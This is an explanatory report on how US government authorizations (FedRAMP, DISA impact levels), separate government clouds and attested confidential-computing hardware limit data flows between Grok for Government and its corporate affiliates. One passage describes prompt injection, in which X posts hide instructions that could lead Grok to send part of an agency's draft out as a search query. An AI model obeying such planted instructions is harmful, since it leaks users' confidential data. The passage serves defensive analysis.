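Grok is going through the older FedRAMP route. According to FedScoop's *Grok-maker xAI gets USDA backing in pursuit of FedRAMP High authorization*, the Agriculture Department is sponsoring the application for Grok Enterprise for Government.

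The company, now SpaceXSI, first has to draw the authorization boundary, which defines the systems and people that the assessment covers. The boundary includes the servers that run the model for agencies, the databases that store agency conversations, and the administrators who maintain them. Consumer Grok, X and Starlink can stay outside. A provider has good reason to keep the boundary small, because everything inside has to meet the controls. A small boundary need not weaken isolation, as long as the provider accounts for whatever crosses it.

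The provider next explains in a security plan how it meets each control. Under FedRAMP's 2026 rules, this information goes in a "Security Decision Record", and the provider is responsible for its accuracy even if a consultant wrote it.

A third-party assessor, an independent firm that the provider usually hires and pays, then checks the plan against the real system. Its staff read the documents, scan for known weaknesses and try to break in. The assessment can be at most three months old when the provider applies to FedRAMP, although an assessor can refresh one up to nine months old by reviewing what has changed.

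The sponsoring agency reads the results and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. If it does, it signs an authorization to operate (ATO) letter and sends it to FedRAMP. FedRAMP now calls its own approval a "certification" to avoid confusion with the ATO. As Schellman explains, FedRAMP certifies that a standard assessment took place and accepts no risk on the government's behalf. If the procurement officer works at the Interior Department, Agriculture's ATO will save Interior a lot of work, but Interior must still decide for itself whether to accept the risk.

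After that, the provider has to keep showing that the service meets the rules. Under the 2026 rules, it reports every quarter on incidents, planned changes and weaknesses it has accepted. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the provider must warn agencies 30 business days before starting a change that brings substantive new security risks. If a change is unusual but doesn't raise such risks, the provider can tell them up to 10 business days after finishing. Moving the government version of Grok onto a login system that it shares with X ought to require advance warning. But SpaceXSI would make that judgement itself, and it might be tempted to choose the later notice if it wanted to merge its systems quickly.

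FedRAMP's new incident rule may help agencies more than SpaceXSI's commercial terms do. It requires a report of any incident that affects, or is likely to affect, the confidentiality of federal customer data. The deadline ranges from 15 minutes to one business day, depending on the class and severity. Unlike the incident clause in SpaceXSI's terms, FedRAMP's definition depends on what happened to the data, so it more plausibly covers a manager's decision to pass agency files to X.

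### What 20x changes

Under 20x, a provider does not need a sponsoring agency, and it is assessed against a set of Key Security Indicators instead of the control lists. The indicators include restricting network traffic and logging changes. A 20x provider might run a script that reads the live firewall settings every hour and raises an alarm if they differ from the approved ones, instead of describing its firewall in a paragraph as a Rev5 provider might.

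Class B providers should have at least one automated check for each indicator, Class C providers must have two, and Class D providers must have four. A provider applying for certification must also show the state of its service as it was within the previous seven days. An independent assessor still reviews services in Class B and above.

Automated checks are especially useful against one risk of common ownership, which is that shared systems tend to build up through small changes that nobody reviews together. An hourly script can catch a new connection to X's network long before an annual assessment would. However, it can only compare the system with what the provider has approved, so the check will pass if someone at SpaceXSI has added X to the approved list.

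### The controls that bear on isolation

The controls come from *NIST SP 800-53*, a National Institute of Standards and Technology catalogue that gives each one a code. A handful of them provide most of the protection that keeps an agency's data away from an affiliate.

Information flow enforcement (AC-4) governs where data may travel, both within the system and between it and other systems. The provider might allow the officer's draft to pass from the chat server to the model and then to encrypted storage, but block it from reaching an analytics database. Boundary protection (SC-7) requires the provider to monitor and control traffic at the system's edge and, at Moderate and above, to block any traffic it has not expressly allowed.

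Customers of a cloud service often take turns on the same memory, disks and chips. The control on shared system resources (SC-4) requires the provider to prevent each user from reading data the last one left behind. If the group ran Grok and X's recommendation system on the same chips, this control would stop fragments of the draft from appearing in a job for X.

The information exchange control (CA-3) requires the provider to approve each connection to another system and document what passes over it. If Grok sends searches to X, the provider must approve and document that connection. The external system services control (SA-9) applies when someone else runs part of the service, such as the login system. The provider must set security requirements for that supplier and monitor whether it meets them.

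The AU family governs which events the provider records in its audit logs, what each record contains, who reviews the records, and how the provider protects them from tampering. These logs should show which administrator opened the officer's draft and when, but if a copy reached X, only X's logs could show who read it there.

Not every level includes all of these controls. SC-7, CA-3, SA-9 and the basic AU controls appear in every Rev5 class, but AC-4 and SC-4 start at Class C. A Rev5 service at Class B must therefore protect its boundary but doesn't have to show that it controls data flows inside it. Class D adds requirements, including measures to prevent the unauthorised removal of data (exfiltration) and a check that whoever transfers data between connected systems has permission to do so. A 20x certificate gives a buyer less certainty about these controls, because the provider shows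 that it meets the indicators rather than the listed controls.

### What IL5 adds

At IL4, a provider may separate customers with software alone if it can show that the separation is strong. IL5 allows only clouds reserved for the federal government or the Defense Department, and DISA requires physical separation from everyone else's systems, including those of state governments and the public. Federal customers may still share hardware with one another.

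If X were a customer of the same cloud, it would count as a non-federal tenant, so its work would have to run on different machines. DISA also treats a provider's server-management systems as part of the infrastructure, which suggests that administrators' tools must be separate too. Administrators have to log in with a hardware token under an arrangement reserved for the IL5 infrastructure, so an engineer couldn't use an ordinary company login.

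The guide is less firm than this suggests. Its general discussion permits logical separation (separation by software) from non-Defense infrastructure at IL5, which seems to conflict with the physical separation it requires a page later. A note also marks the IL5 rules as under review. DISA lists the connection between the management systems and the provider's corporate network among the matters to examine before granting IL4 or IL5, but says it has no specifics to offer. That connection is one of the most likely weak points for a group that wants its companies to share infrastructure.

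Staff rules are also stricter at IL4 and IL5. Anyone with access to the systems must be a US citizen, US national or other "US person", a category that includes permanent residents. At IL5, staff who can reach customer data generally need a Tier 4 background investigation, while those who can't need only a less demanding Tier 2. These requirements cover a person's nationality and record, not which other companies in the group they work for, so someone who meets them could in principle also do work for X.

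### What the levels leave open

DISA authorizes a particular service, "not the CSP [cloud service provider] itself". FedRAMP also certifies individual services. A buyer therefore can't use an IL5 authorization for one version of Grok to judge Grok Business, Grok inside X, or how SpaceX handles data elsewhere.

In these assessments, an affiliate outside the boundary counts as an outside system like any other. Sharing an owner gives X no special access, and a connection to X needs the same approval and paperwork as a connection to an unrelated company. In one way this is better than SpaceXSI's commercial contract, which leaves X's position unclear.

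The weakness is that the provider approves its own data flows. AC-4 requires it to enforce the flows it has approved, and CA-3 requires it to document its connections, but neither bans a flow to an affiliate. SpaceXSI could approve a connection to X, describe it accurately in the plan and pass the assessor's tests. SA-9 would then make SpaceXSI responsible for monitoring X's compliance, although Elon Musk controls both. The real outside check is the agency's official, who can read the list of connections and refuse to sign, but who would miss the connection to X by reading only the certificate.

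The levels also do little to limit the purposes for which a provider may use data. In FedRAMP's control lists, "training" always refers to training staff. *NIST SP 800-53* has a family of controls on processing personal information, one of which limits processing to stated purposes, but FedRAMP has not put that family in any of its classes. Even if it had, the controls would not cover a price ceiling, which is not personal information. Whether a provider may train a model on agency data therefore depends mainly on the contract, including clauses such as those M-25-22 directs agencies to include.

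DISA goes further than FedRAMP here. Providers may use Defense data only as their contract specifies, and may not "data mine" the department's email, files or communications for any other purpose, so a contract that doesn't mention training would not permit it. But the provider owns the logs it creates about the department's use of the service, including those it keeps for billing and capacity planning, unless the contract provides otherwise. Even at IL5, usage records have weaker protection than content, as they do in SpaceXSI's commercial terms.

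### Where the products stand

Buyers cannot tell from a product's name alone what the government has approved. The table is current as of November 2026, except for the Grok for Government entry, which dates from the product's launch on the department's platform.

| Product | Scale | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Enterprise for Government | FedRAMP, Rev5 | Application for Class D (High) in process |
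| Grok for Government | Defense Department | Accredited for CUI at IL5 |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and API | FedRAMP, 20x | Class C (Moderate), from the pilot |
| Gemini for Government | FedRAMP, 20x | Class B (Low), from the pilot |
| Perplexity Enterprise and API | FedRAMP, 20x | Class C (Moderate), under the full 2026 rules |

Will (2026) reported in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* that Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, was the first company to earn Class C under the full rules. The General Services Administration and the Agriculture Department can now use its service. ChatGPT and Gemini for Government earned their certifications during the pilot, before the rules were final. Anthropic had started the process, and no product had yet reached Class D through 20x. Gemini's Class B entry covers only Gemini for Government, because other Google services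 that include Gemini need their own approval.

An authorized service can change under a single approval, as ChatGPT has. Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, reported that OpenAI added its GPT-5.6 models to the authorized service in August. Features can arrive later than models, and when OpenAI announced the authorization, it said that agencies would get Codex Cloud, its hosted coding tool, "soon". OpenAI gives agencies a list of supported features along with its security evidence, and the procurement officer would need to check that list before pasting in the draft.

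The Agriculture Department's sponsorship of Grok has not yet led to an authorization. In late November, the FedRAMP Marketplace entry that matches the application's class, route and date showed no authorization letters from any agency, and its status had been "Agency Auth In Process" since April 10. Schellman estimated that the process could take a couple of years, according to FedScoop. The process would then end after June 2027, when FedRAMP stops accepting new Rev5 certifications, so SpaceXSI may have to finish sooner or switch to 20x.

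By April, the Treasury, the Department of Health and Human Services and the Office of Personnel Management were already using Grok to some degree. The 42-cent OneGov deal doesn't show that Grok meets FedRAMP or Impact Level requirements. GSA (2025) described the deal as including an "upgrade path" to subscriptions "aligned" with both, but neither FedRAMP nor DISA has a grade called "aligned".

Grok is further along at the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, than it is with FedRAMP. The department has put Grok for Government on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, with accreditation for CUI at IL5. IL5 builds on FedRAMP High, and Grok's FedRAMP High application is unfinished, but DISA's guide lets the department assess a service against the High baseline itself without waiting for FedRAMP to list it. The announcement does not specify whether the department did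 so for Grok.

The department credits the product to "Starshield AI", which shares its name with the SpaceX business that sells satellite services to governments. That business is a likely bidder for some of the department's contracts. If a Defense procurement officer used Grok to compare satellite offers, DISA's rules would forbid the provider from using those conversations to prepare its own bid, but the staffing rules would not stop the same cleared employee from working on both the AI tool and the bid.

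## How does a separate government cloud work, and what still crosses its edge?

A supplier that wants IL5 approval, which covers sensitive but unclassified information, usually builds a second copy of its service and connects it to the commercial one as little as possible. The copy runs the same kind of model, but on different machines and with different people maintaining it. If the supplier does this well, X has no more access to a Defense officer's comparison of satellite offers than a stranger would. But repairing and updating the copy is hard without some connection to the commercial side.

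### Building the second copy

The provider first opens new accounts in a cloud region reserved for government work. Amazon's version, AWS GovCloud, is a pair of US regions with their own sign-in system, so credentials from Amazon's ordinary cloud do not work there. Inside those accounts, the provider sets up a private network that blocks all traffic by default, then opens a few routes one at a time, such as one from the department's own network and one for incoming software.

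Users and administrators need a separate identity system too. Defense staff normally log in with the department's smart card, and the provider's administrators get accounts that exist only on the government side. If administrators used their normal company login instead, anyone who broke into that login system could reach both copies.

The provider also creates the encryption keys inside the region and never exports them, so a stolen backup would be unreadable anywhere else. Whoever controls the servers could still read the officer's text, because the software has to decrypt it before the model can work on it. Some newer hardware is designed to prevent that access.

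The model arrives only after that. A trained model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights. An engineer on the commercial side signs the file, and staff on the government side check the signature, scan the software that comes with it and load the weights onto their own chips. Copying the weights in does not send any of the agency's data out.

When the officer submits the satellite offers, servers in the region run the text through the model and store the conversation in the region's own database. Answering a question does not change the model's weights. To train on the offers, somebody would have to copy them into a separate training run. If no route leads from the region to the commercial training systems, copying the offers there would take a deliberate decision or a serious mistake. The provider could also train a model on the offers inside the region, but it would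 have to keep the resulting weights there, because the model might repeat parts of the offers.

Usage records should also stay inside the government cloud, and government-side staff should monitor the service on their own dashboards. Billing often weakens this rule. According to Amazon's documentation, each GovCloud account is tied to an ordinary Amazon account that handles its bills and usage reports. A rough record of how much an office uses the service, and when, therefore leaves the region through billing.

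### Four ways to separate a customer

Many business products use logical separation instead of a second copy. All customers share the same machines, and the software checks a customer number before it releases any record. This is cheap, and every customer gets updates at once. But the same administrators look after everyone's data, and one faulty check can expose a customer's files to somebody else.

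A dedicated government region is the design described above. The provider still decides what may leave it, subject to the government's approval.

In a third arrangement, the provider runs its model inside a platform the customer controls. The customer owns the accounts, the network and the keys, while the provider supplies the model and the engineers who keep it working. Those engineers log in through the customer's system, so the customer can see when they do and close an outgoing route without asking anyone.

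The customer can also run an open-weights model, meaning one whose developer has published the model's weights for others to download, such as Meta's Llama or NVIDIA's Nemotron. *Oracle Expands AI Infrastructure Options for U.S. Government Customers* (Guerra, 2026) describes Oracle's plan to offer Nemotron to agencies alongside Grok. xAI published the weights of Grok-1 in 2024 and Grok 2.5 in 2025, so an agency could run an old version of Grok with no connection to SpaceX. It would need its own chips and engineers, and it would give up the newer models.

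Even running open weights can send some data outside the agency. vLLM, a popular free program for running such models, sends anonymous usage statistics to its developers unless the operator turns this off. Those developers have no connection to X, but an agency might still not want them to know which models it runs.

| Data path | Logical separation in a shared cloud | Dedicated government region | Provider-run model in the customer's platform | Open weights run by the customer |
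|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Only the contract prevents it | Closed unless the provider exports data | Closed unless the customer lets data out | Closed |
| Staff access | Open to authorised staff | Limited to screened staff | Limited, and the customer controls logins | Closed unless the customer brings in the provider |
| Usage records and de-identified data | Open | Partly closed, since billing often leaves | Mostly closed | Closed once the customer turns off reporting |
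| Searches sent to an affiliate | Open if search is on | Open if search is on | The customer can block them | Closed unless the customer adds search |
| Shared systems and administrators | Open | Mostly closed, though management tools need checking | Mostly closed | Closed |

Separate servers do little about searches, because a search feature is supposed to reach outside.

An agency can also buy a model from a host in a different corporate group. On August 28, 2026, AWS (2026) added Grok 4.6 to Amazon Bedrock, its service for renting models from several developers, in both GovCloud regions. Amazon's documentation describes a design in which Amazon runs Bedrock models in accounts it controls and the developers cannot see customers' prompts. If that design applies to Grok 4.6, which a buyer should confirm, an agency that buys it this way should have much less to fear from X. The agency has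 to trust Amazon instead, which is probably a good exchange for most work. But Amazon is building its own satellite internet network, Amazon Leo, so the officer with the satellite offers would have moved them from one possible bidder to another.

### What the suppliers promised on GenAI.mil

The War Department (2025) opened GenAI.mil on December 9, 2025, with Google's Gemini for Government as the first assistant. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Grok would go live later that month, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The department didn't add Grok for Government until August 31, 2026, the same day it added ChatGPT Mil. By then GenAI.mil had more than 1.7 million users in a workforce of over 3 million. In September, Graham (2026) reported more than 2 million users in a single week.

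All three assistants hold IL5 accreditation, but the companies' public promises differ. OpenAI's are the clearest. Its *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) states that data on the platform "remains isolated to the government environment", that the system runs in authorized government cloud infrastructure, and that OpenAI does not use the data to train its "public or commercial models". When GenAI.mil opened, Google also said that it never uses the platform's data to train its public models. Neither promise rules out training a model that only the government uses. Such a model would be less worrying than a public one, but it might still repeat one office's drafts to another office or to a contractor with access.

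Nobody has made an equivalent public promise about Grok for Government. xAI did not mention isolation or training in *Supporting the DOW's mission with AI* (2025), and neither did the Department of War when it launched the product. In *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported the promises for ChatGPT Mil but none for Grok. The closest statement is in *OneGov Offerings Available Now*, where the reseller Carahsoft advertises "no-data-training policies" for xAI's offer to agencies in general.

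The lack of a published ban does not show that SpaceX trains on military data. DISA's rules hold the provider to its contract, which may well contain a stricter ban than anything OpenAI has published. But the public has no published commitment to hold the company to, and soldiers and officials choosing between three assistants on one page can't compare them on this point. Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* presents the wider choice as a chance to get a first, second and third opinion. An officer who asks all three about the same draft gives it to three suppliers, so it is only as safe as the supplier with the weakest protections.

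### Who runs Grok for Government, and on whose servers?

Press reports indicate that Starshield AI comes from the former xAI, although its name suggests SpaceX's satellite business for governments. DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* described the product as an xAI model adapted for federal use, and Quiroz-Gutierrez named SpaceXAI as the company that runs Grok. The supplier is therefore a SpaceX company, but public sources don't show which legal entity signed the contract or employs the administrators. DefenseScoop asked xAI and SpaceX for comment and got no reply.

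The servers' location is less clear. In June 2026 the department's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, gave a statement in a lawsuit over the gas turbines that power xAI's data centres around Memphis. He argued that closing the power plant would leave xAI less able to train new versions of Grok, including what he called the "Grok Gov Model", according to Terrill (2026), *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury*. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *U.S. gov't asks court to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against Elon Musk's xAI* puts the government's case more strongly, describing the Grok model as running at Colossus 2, one of those data centres. The two accounts are compatible if SpaceX trains the government model in Memphis and some copies run elsewhere.

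Some copies of Grok almost certainly run inside the department's top-secret network. Stanley also said that the department uses Grok in Maven Smart System, its targeting and intelligence software, and that Maven's users process nearly two billion tokens (fragments of text, on average a little shorter than a word) a day on that network. He didn't say how many of those went through Grok. But the department keeps the network off the public internet, so any Grok model used there has to be a copy inside it.

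That reasoning does not apply to GenAI.mil, which handles unclassified work. AWS began offering Grok in GovCloud three days before the GenAI.mil launch, which makes Amazon a plausible host, though AWS did not mention GenAI.mil. Oracle had announced similar plans in March. According to Carahsoft's page, Colossus powers the civilian offer. SpaceX could also have set aside its own machines for the military. IL5 requires physical separation from non-federal customers, which should rule out only running consumer Grok and Grok for Government on the same servers.

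Isolation depends partly on who owns the data centre. On Amazon's or Oracle's machines, SpaceX staff might never need to touch the servers, whereas in a SpaceX data centre the people who replace the disks would work for the same group as X. The department's officials should be able to find out who owns it from the security plan, but the public can't.

### Updates, crash reports and flagged conversations

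Models go out of date within months, so updates have to cross the edge regularly. At launch, ChatGPT Mil ran GPT-5.4 Terra, and an OpenAI source told DefenseScoop that GPT-5.6 Terra would follow soon. Weights bring data in, but the software around them could include a new connection out, such as a feature that calls a service on the commercial side or a reporting tool that an engineer forgot to remove. The government's staff can block most of these connections by testing each version on a closed network and watching for attempts to connect out. This testing takes time, which is one reason government users often get older models.

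Crash reports go the other way, out of the government cloud. When a program fails, it can save a copy of what was in its memory, and in a model server that might include the text it was working on. The engineers who know the software best usually work on the commercial side and want to see the report. In 2023, Microsoft tried to explain how hackers had obtained a key that let them read email at US agencies. Its best theory was that a crash report containing the key had moved from an isolated network to an ordinary corporate one. Microsoft later said it had never found a crash report with the key in it, so the theory remains unproved, but the company had acknowledged that its standard debugging process moved crash reports between those networks. It is safer to debug inside the region, or to have government-side staff remove the memory contents before sending a report out.

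Abuse monitoring is more awkward, because the flagged conversations may be the most sensitive ones. Military users ask about weapons and hacking for legitimate reasons, and a filter built for the public would flag many of their conversations. The provider can run its filter inside the region and have the department's staff review what it flags, or it can send flagged conversations to its central team. Neither the suppliers nor the department said in their announcements who reviews them on GenAI.mil. SpaceX would have a particular reason to keep them inside the region, since an investigations team that served both Grok and X would otherwise receive military conversations.

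When everything stays inside a separate government cloud, the supplier can no longer see how the customer uses its model. DefenseScoop reported that Anthropic lost its place on GenAI.mil after it insisted on contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons. Even if the Pentagon had accepted those terms, Anthropic would have struggled to check compliance from outside a sealed system.

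### Microsoft's digital escorts

Support staff outside a government cloud can help run it without logging in. In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems, including some that held IL4 and IL5 data. The department's staffing rules barred those engineers from handling that data, so Microsoft used "digital escorts", workers in the United States with security clearances, as go-betweens.

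An engineer in China would describe a job, such as fixing a firewall or installing an update, and an escort would enter the commands on the government system, sometimes by pasting in what the engineer had sent. Many escorts had much less technical skill than the engineers they supervised, and some earned little more than the minimum wage. One told ProPublica that escorts trusted the engineers' work not to be malicious but could not really tell. A former Microsoft engineer said that if a harmful script had a harmless name, an escort would run it without knowing what it did.

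ProPublica did not report that anyone had stolen data this way. Microsoft replied that its staff and contractors followed the government's requirements and that its workers abroad had no direct access to customer data or systems. It said it trained the escorts, reviewed requests internally, and had disclosed the arrangement to the government. Yet several former officials had not heard of it, and DISA's spokesman had trouble finding anybody who had. ProPublica later obtained a security plan, submitted by Microsoft in 2025, that mentioned escorted access but not that the escorted workers were in China.

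Microsoft stopped using engineers based in China for the department's cloud within days of the first report. Hegseth ordered a review, and in August announced a formal letter of concern to Microsoft and an outside audit of the programme at the company's expense. The department then changed its rules to bar suppliers from using staff based in China on its systems, and Congress wrote a similar ban into the annual defence law that December.

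These changes address foreign adversaries, not affiliates. Suppose Grok for Government develops a database fault, and the best database engineer in the SpaceX group works at X. She is an American in California, so a ban based on location doesn't affect her. A cleared colleague could share a screen with her and type what she suggests. This would be a sensible way to fix the fault quickly, but she might see the officer's satellite offers while she helped. To prevent this, the department would need a rule about who employs the person giving the instructions, in addition to the rules about who is typing.

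### What a search on X reveals

In December 2025 the War Department promised that Grok's users on GenAI.mil would get "real-time global insights from the X platform". xAI repeated the promise and called the access "unique". Such access could be useful to the military because news of an explosion or a protest often appears on X first.

One query with a supplier's name in it reveals little, but Grok may send several to answer a single question. If the procurement officer asked about a satellite bidder, Grok could search X for the company's name with "outage", then for its chief engineer's name, then for complaints from a particular region. The offer never leaves the government cloud, but X's servers would receive three queries in a minute from a military service's address. Anyone at X with access to the search logs could work out which bidder the officer is considering and what worries them.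 The risk is greater for an intelligence analyst, because a burst of searches for one small port could reveal where the military is about to act.

Removing the user's name from a search query protects the person asking, but the words of the query still show its subject. According to Microsoft's documentation, its office assistant, 365 Copilot, sends short queries to the company's search engine, Bing, without the identity of the user or the organisation. Mixing military queries with those of millions of ordinary users would hide their origin better, as long as X could not separate them again by address or timing.

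A live search can also send out more than its topic. Anyone can post on X, and a post can contain hidden instructions for AI models that read it. If Grok followed an instruction to search for the first paragraph of the document it was working on, X would receive that text as a query. Developers train models to ignore such instructions, but no one has made this completely reliable.

A one-way copy avoids these problems. X would send its public posts to a store inside the government cloud, and Grok would search the store. X would know that the department takes a feed, but not what anyone searches for in it. The department would need the whole feed, because requesting only posts about one region would reveal the same interest as a search. It could enforce the direction with a data diode, a device that physically passes data only one way. X carries about 350 million posts a day. Assuming two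 kilobytes for each post's text and details, the feed would be about 700 gigabytes a day, which a large cloud can easily store. Images and video would add far more. The department would also have to delete posts that users delete, and holding so many Americans' posts would raise privacy questions.

OpenAI seems to have chosen something close to this for ChatGPT Mil. DefenseScoop's source described an "Offline Search" that gives detailed citations and that the operators can update with new information. The name and the updates suggest that it searches a stored copy, though OpenAI has not published the design.

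Google's position is closer to SpaceX's, because it owns the search engine. When GenAI.mil opened, the department advertised Gemini's answers as grounded in Google Search. Google's documentation for cloud customers describes two versions of this grounding. With the ordinary version, Google keeps prompts and answers for 30 days. The other, meant for regulated customers, searches a smaller index of the web and does not log customer data. The department didn't specify which version its staff would use.

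The August 2026 launch announcement for Grok lists reasoning modes, workspaces, saved projects and reusable "playbooks", but does not mention X. The department had promoted access to X eight months earlier, so the omission suggests that the feature was not ready or that somebody had decided against it. But the list may be incomplete, and the department has not publicly withdrawn the promise. An officer who uses Grok on GenAI.mil could ask the platform's administrators whether it can search X and, if so, whether the queries go to X's servers or to a copy inside the department's cloud.

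## Can encryption and attested hardware replace trust in the owner?

AI providers routinely encrypt customer data in storage and in transit, but even in a separate government cloud, the server has to decrypt the procurement officer's draft before the model can process it. During processing, the text sits unprotected in memory, as Kerner (2026) explains in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, and whoever runs the server can copy it.

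Methods exist for computing on data that stays encrypted, but they are far too slow for AI, so for now the data has to be decrypted on someone's hardware. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), a review of a Google system by the security firm NCC Group, estimates that running a modern model takes millions to billions of times more computation than the simple tasks these methods can handle.

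### Who holds the keys

The provider usually holds the encryption keys, as SpaceXSI does under its data processing addendum. Encryption then protects the data from thieves, but not from the provider or anyone in its corporate group to whom it gives access.

With a customer-managed key, the customer keeps a master key in a cloud company's key service and decides who may use it. The provider locks each stored file with a separate small key, then locks that key with the master key. To open a stored conversation, the provider's software asks the key service to unlock the small key, and the service checks the customer's rules. The customer doesn't see what happens to the text afterwards. If the provider also runs the key service, it controls the machines that enforce the customer's rules.

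A customer can also keep the master key on its own hardware or with an unrelated company, so the provider can't open stored data unless a key holder outside the group approves its request. This helps protect the data from an affiliate, because Elon Musk could order SpaceXSI to open its files but couldn't order the outside key holder to help. But the key holder still has to approve requests whenever the customer uses the stored data, and a request to open the draft looks the same whether the software will summarise it or copy it to X.

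If the agency withdraws its key the day after it awards the contract, the stored conversations and their backups become unreadable, though perhaps not at once, because servers often keep unlocked keys for a short time. Withdrawal doesn't affect material that has already left in readable form, such as a copy an engineer saved elsewhere, a search that Grok sent to X, or a model trained on the draft. Usage records often have separate keys, so they may stay readable. The agency also loses access to its own history, permanently if it destroys the key.

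A key holder could make better decisions if it knew exactly what software was requesting the key. Recent processors and graphics chips can supply that information.

### What the chip proves

Confidential computing processes data inside hardware designed to hide it from the machine's operator. If SpaceXSI offered it for Grok, the officer's draft would go through roughly these steps.

SpaceXSI would run Grok's software inside a protected area of a server's main processor. The processor encrypts that area's memory with a key that the rest of the machine never receives, so the server's operating system and administrators can read only encrypted data. The graphics chips, which do most of the model's computation, switch into a matching protected mode, and the processor encrypts the data it exchanges with them.

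As the software loads, the processor calculates a measurement, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The processor signs the measurement with a key that is unique to that chip and certified by the manufacturer, so a customer can confirm that the signature came from a genuine AMD or Intel processor. The graphics chip signs a separate report.

The software inside the protected area also creates a new pair of encryption keys and keeps the private key inside that area. The processor ties the public key to the signed statement, along with a random number that the officer's computer has just sent, so nobody can pass off an old statement as new. The signed statement is called a remote attestation.

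The officer's computer then checks the signature, the random number, the version of the chip's internal software and the measurement, which has to match an approved version of Grok's software. It sends the draft only if every check passes, over an encrypted session that only the software inside the protected area can read.

A key service can run the same checks. *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, from Confidential AI, which sells such systems, describes releasing a stored key only to a machine that presents the right attestation. An outside key holder could then refuse to release the key to a copy of the software that someone at SpaceXSI had altered.

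AI developers have their own reason to want this hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain in a paper on confidential inference that it can protect a model's weights as well as customers' data, which is useful when a developer's model runs in somebody else's data centre.

### Why outsiders have to see the software

A measurement identifies a program but doesn't show whether the program handles data as promised. If SpaceXSI wrote software that copied every prompt to X, the chip would still sign its measurement.

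Somebody outside the company therefore has to read the software. Ideally, the company publishes the source code, and outsiders compile it and get the same measurement. But compilers and packaging tools often introduce small differences, such as the time of the build, and a single different byte changes the measurement. Companies that can't get an exact match sometimes publish the compiled program instead, which experts can inspect with more effort.

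A public software log keeps the provider from publishing one honest version of its software while secretly sending a particular agency to another. The provider has to enter each version's measurement in the log before using it, the log never drops an entry, and the customer's computer rejects any version that isn't listed. SpaceXSI could still build a spying version for one agency, but it would have to list that version where researchers could see it and ask what it was for.

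People can discover cheating by checking the log, but the log doesn't prevent it. The log's keeper could also show different lists to different people. Stronger logs link their entries mathematically, so outsiders can compare what they were shown and detect a missing or altered entry, whereas with a plain list they have to trust the keeper.

### Apple, Meta and Google

Three companies with large consumer businesses have built systems along these lines, and they differ most in how much an outsider can check.

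Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. It designed the servers to hide requests from everyone, including its own administrators, and to give staff no privileged access while the servers are running. In 2026 it extended the system to Google's data centres, using Intel processors and NVIDIA graphics chips, so it now has to hide requests from Google too. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* commits the company to publishing all the programs involved and giving researchers access to live servers in a research mode. Google Cloud says the two companies also built open-source software for the underlying machines so that outsiders could inspect it.

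Apple supplements the processor's protection with an add-only public record of the Google hardware it uses, and for the most sensitive components it requires attestation from at least two unrelated manufacturers. Apple still decides which software its devices trust, so a customer's protection against Apple itself depends on what Apple makes public. Its announcement cites no outside audit of the extension, and Apple planned to phase in the full protections over a summer preview.

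Meta has come closer than any other social media group to proving that it keeps users' data out of its own reach. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a chat can read them, so Meta can't run an AI model over them in the ordinary way. To offer summaries of unread messages and help with writing, Meta built Private Processing. *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a design paper last revised in October 2026, sets the goal of keeping shared messages unavailable to Meta, WhatsApp or anyone else. The phone checks an attestation before it sends anything. An outside relay company, currently Fastly, hides the phone's internet address while Meta's systems choose a server, so that an insider can't easily steer one person's messages to a compromised machine.

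Meta promises to release the programs, but only to "eligible researchers". It keeps the models and their standing instructions private. Cloudflare, another outside company, maintains the software log. The log is a simple list without the mathematical chaining, so users have to trust Cloudflare not to rewrite it.

Before launch, Meta paid the security firm Trail of Bits to look for weaknesses. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 problems, eight of them severe. In one, the server loaded a settings file after the processor had taken its measurement. A malicious Meta employee could have used that file to load extra code, for example to copy every message to a secret server, and the phone's checks would still have passed. In another, the attestation contained no random number from the phone, so an attacker who broke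 into one protected server once could have kept impersonating the service from anywhere.

Meta fixed both. It fully resolved 16 of the 28 problems, partly resolved four, and gave reasons for leaving eight minor ones. NCC Group found 21 more in a separate audit, according to heise online's *Writing Help*. CyberInsider's *WhatsApp's AI system passes security audit but with asterisks* reports that NCC Group thought the design was strong but warned about its critical dependencies.

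The audits are good evidence that the approach can work, but they are stronger evidence that a customer shouldn't rely on a valid attestation alone. Meta had capable engineers and strong reasons to get this right, yet its first design would have let an insider read messages without failing any of the phone's checks. Trail of Bits found the flaws because Meta let the firm examine the system in detail.

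Some data also leaves Meta's protected area by design. If a question needs current information, the model writes a web search, and the system sends it unencrypted to Meta's ordinary servers, which pass it to a search engine. That is the same path as Grok's searches on X, but with limits. Meta allows at most five searches per question and 100 characters per search, doesn't attach the user's identity, shows the user exactly what it sent and lets the user turn searching off. SpaceXSI could adopt all of these limits for business customers without buying special hardware.

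In November 2025, Google announced Private AI Compute, which brings its Gemini models to features on Pixel phones. In *Private AI Compute*, Google promises "No access", meaning that not even Google can see the data. Anderson and colleagues, who spent 100 working days reviewing the system and writing the public report, reached a narrower conclusion. They found strong protection against a rogue employee, but said that Google could still expose the data if it decided to do so "as a whole organization".

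The danger with a common owner is mainly a decision by the company's leaders, and the Google design that NCC Group reviewed doesn't protect against one because Google runs the checks itself. A Meta user's phone examines the attestation. In the Google design, a Pixel phone trusts a fixed public key and relies on Google's internal systems to let only approved software use the matching private key. Google also designs the chips that run the model. NCC Group didn't think Google had overlooked any commercially reasonable safeguard, and the flaws it found in the components it tested were mostly minor, such as a hard-to-exploit way of working out who had sent a request.

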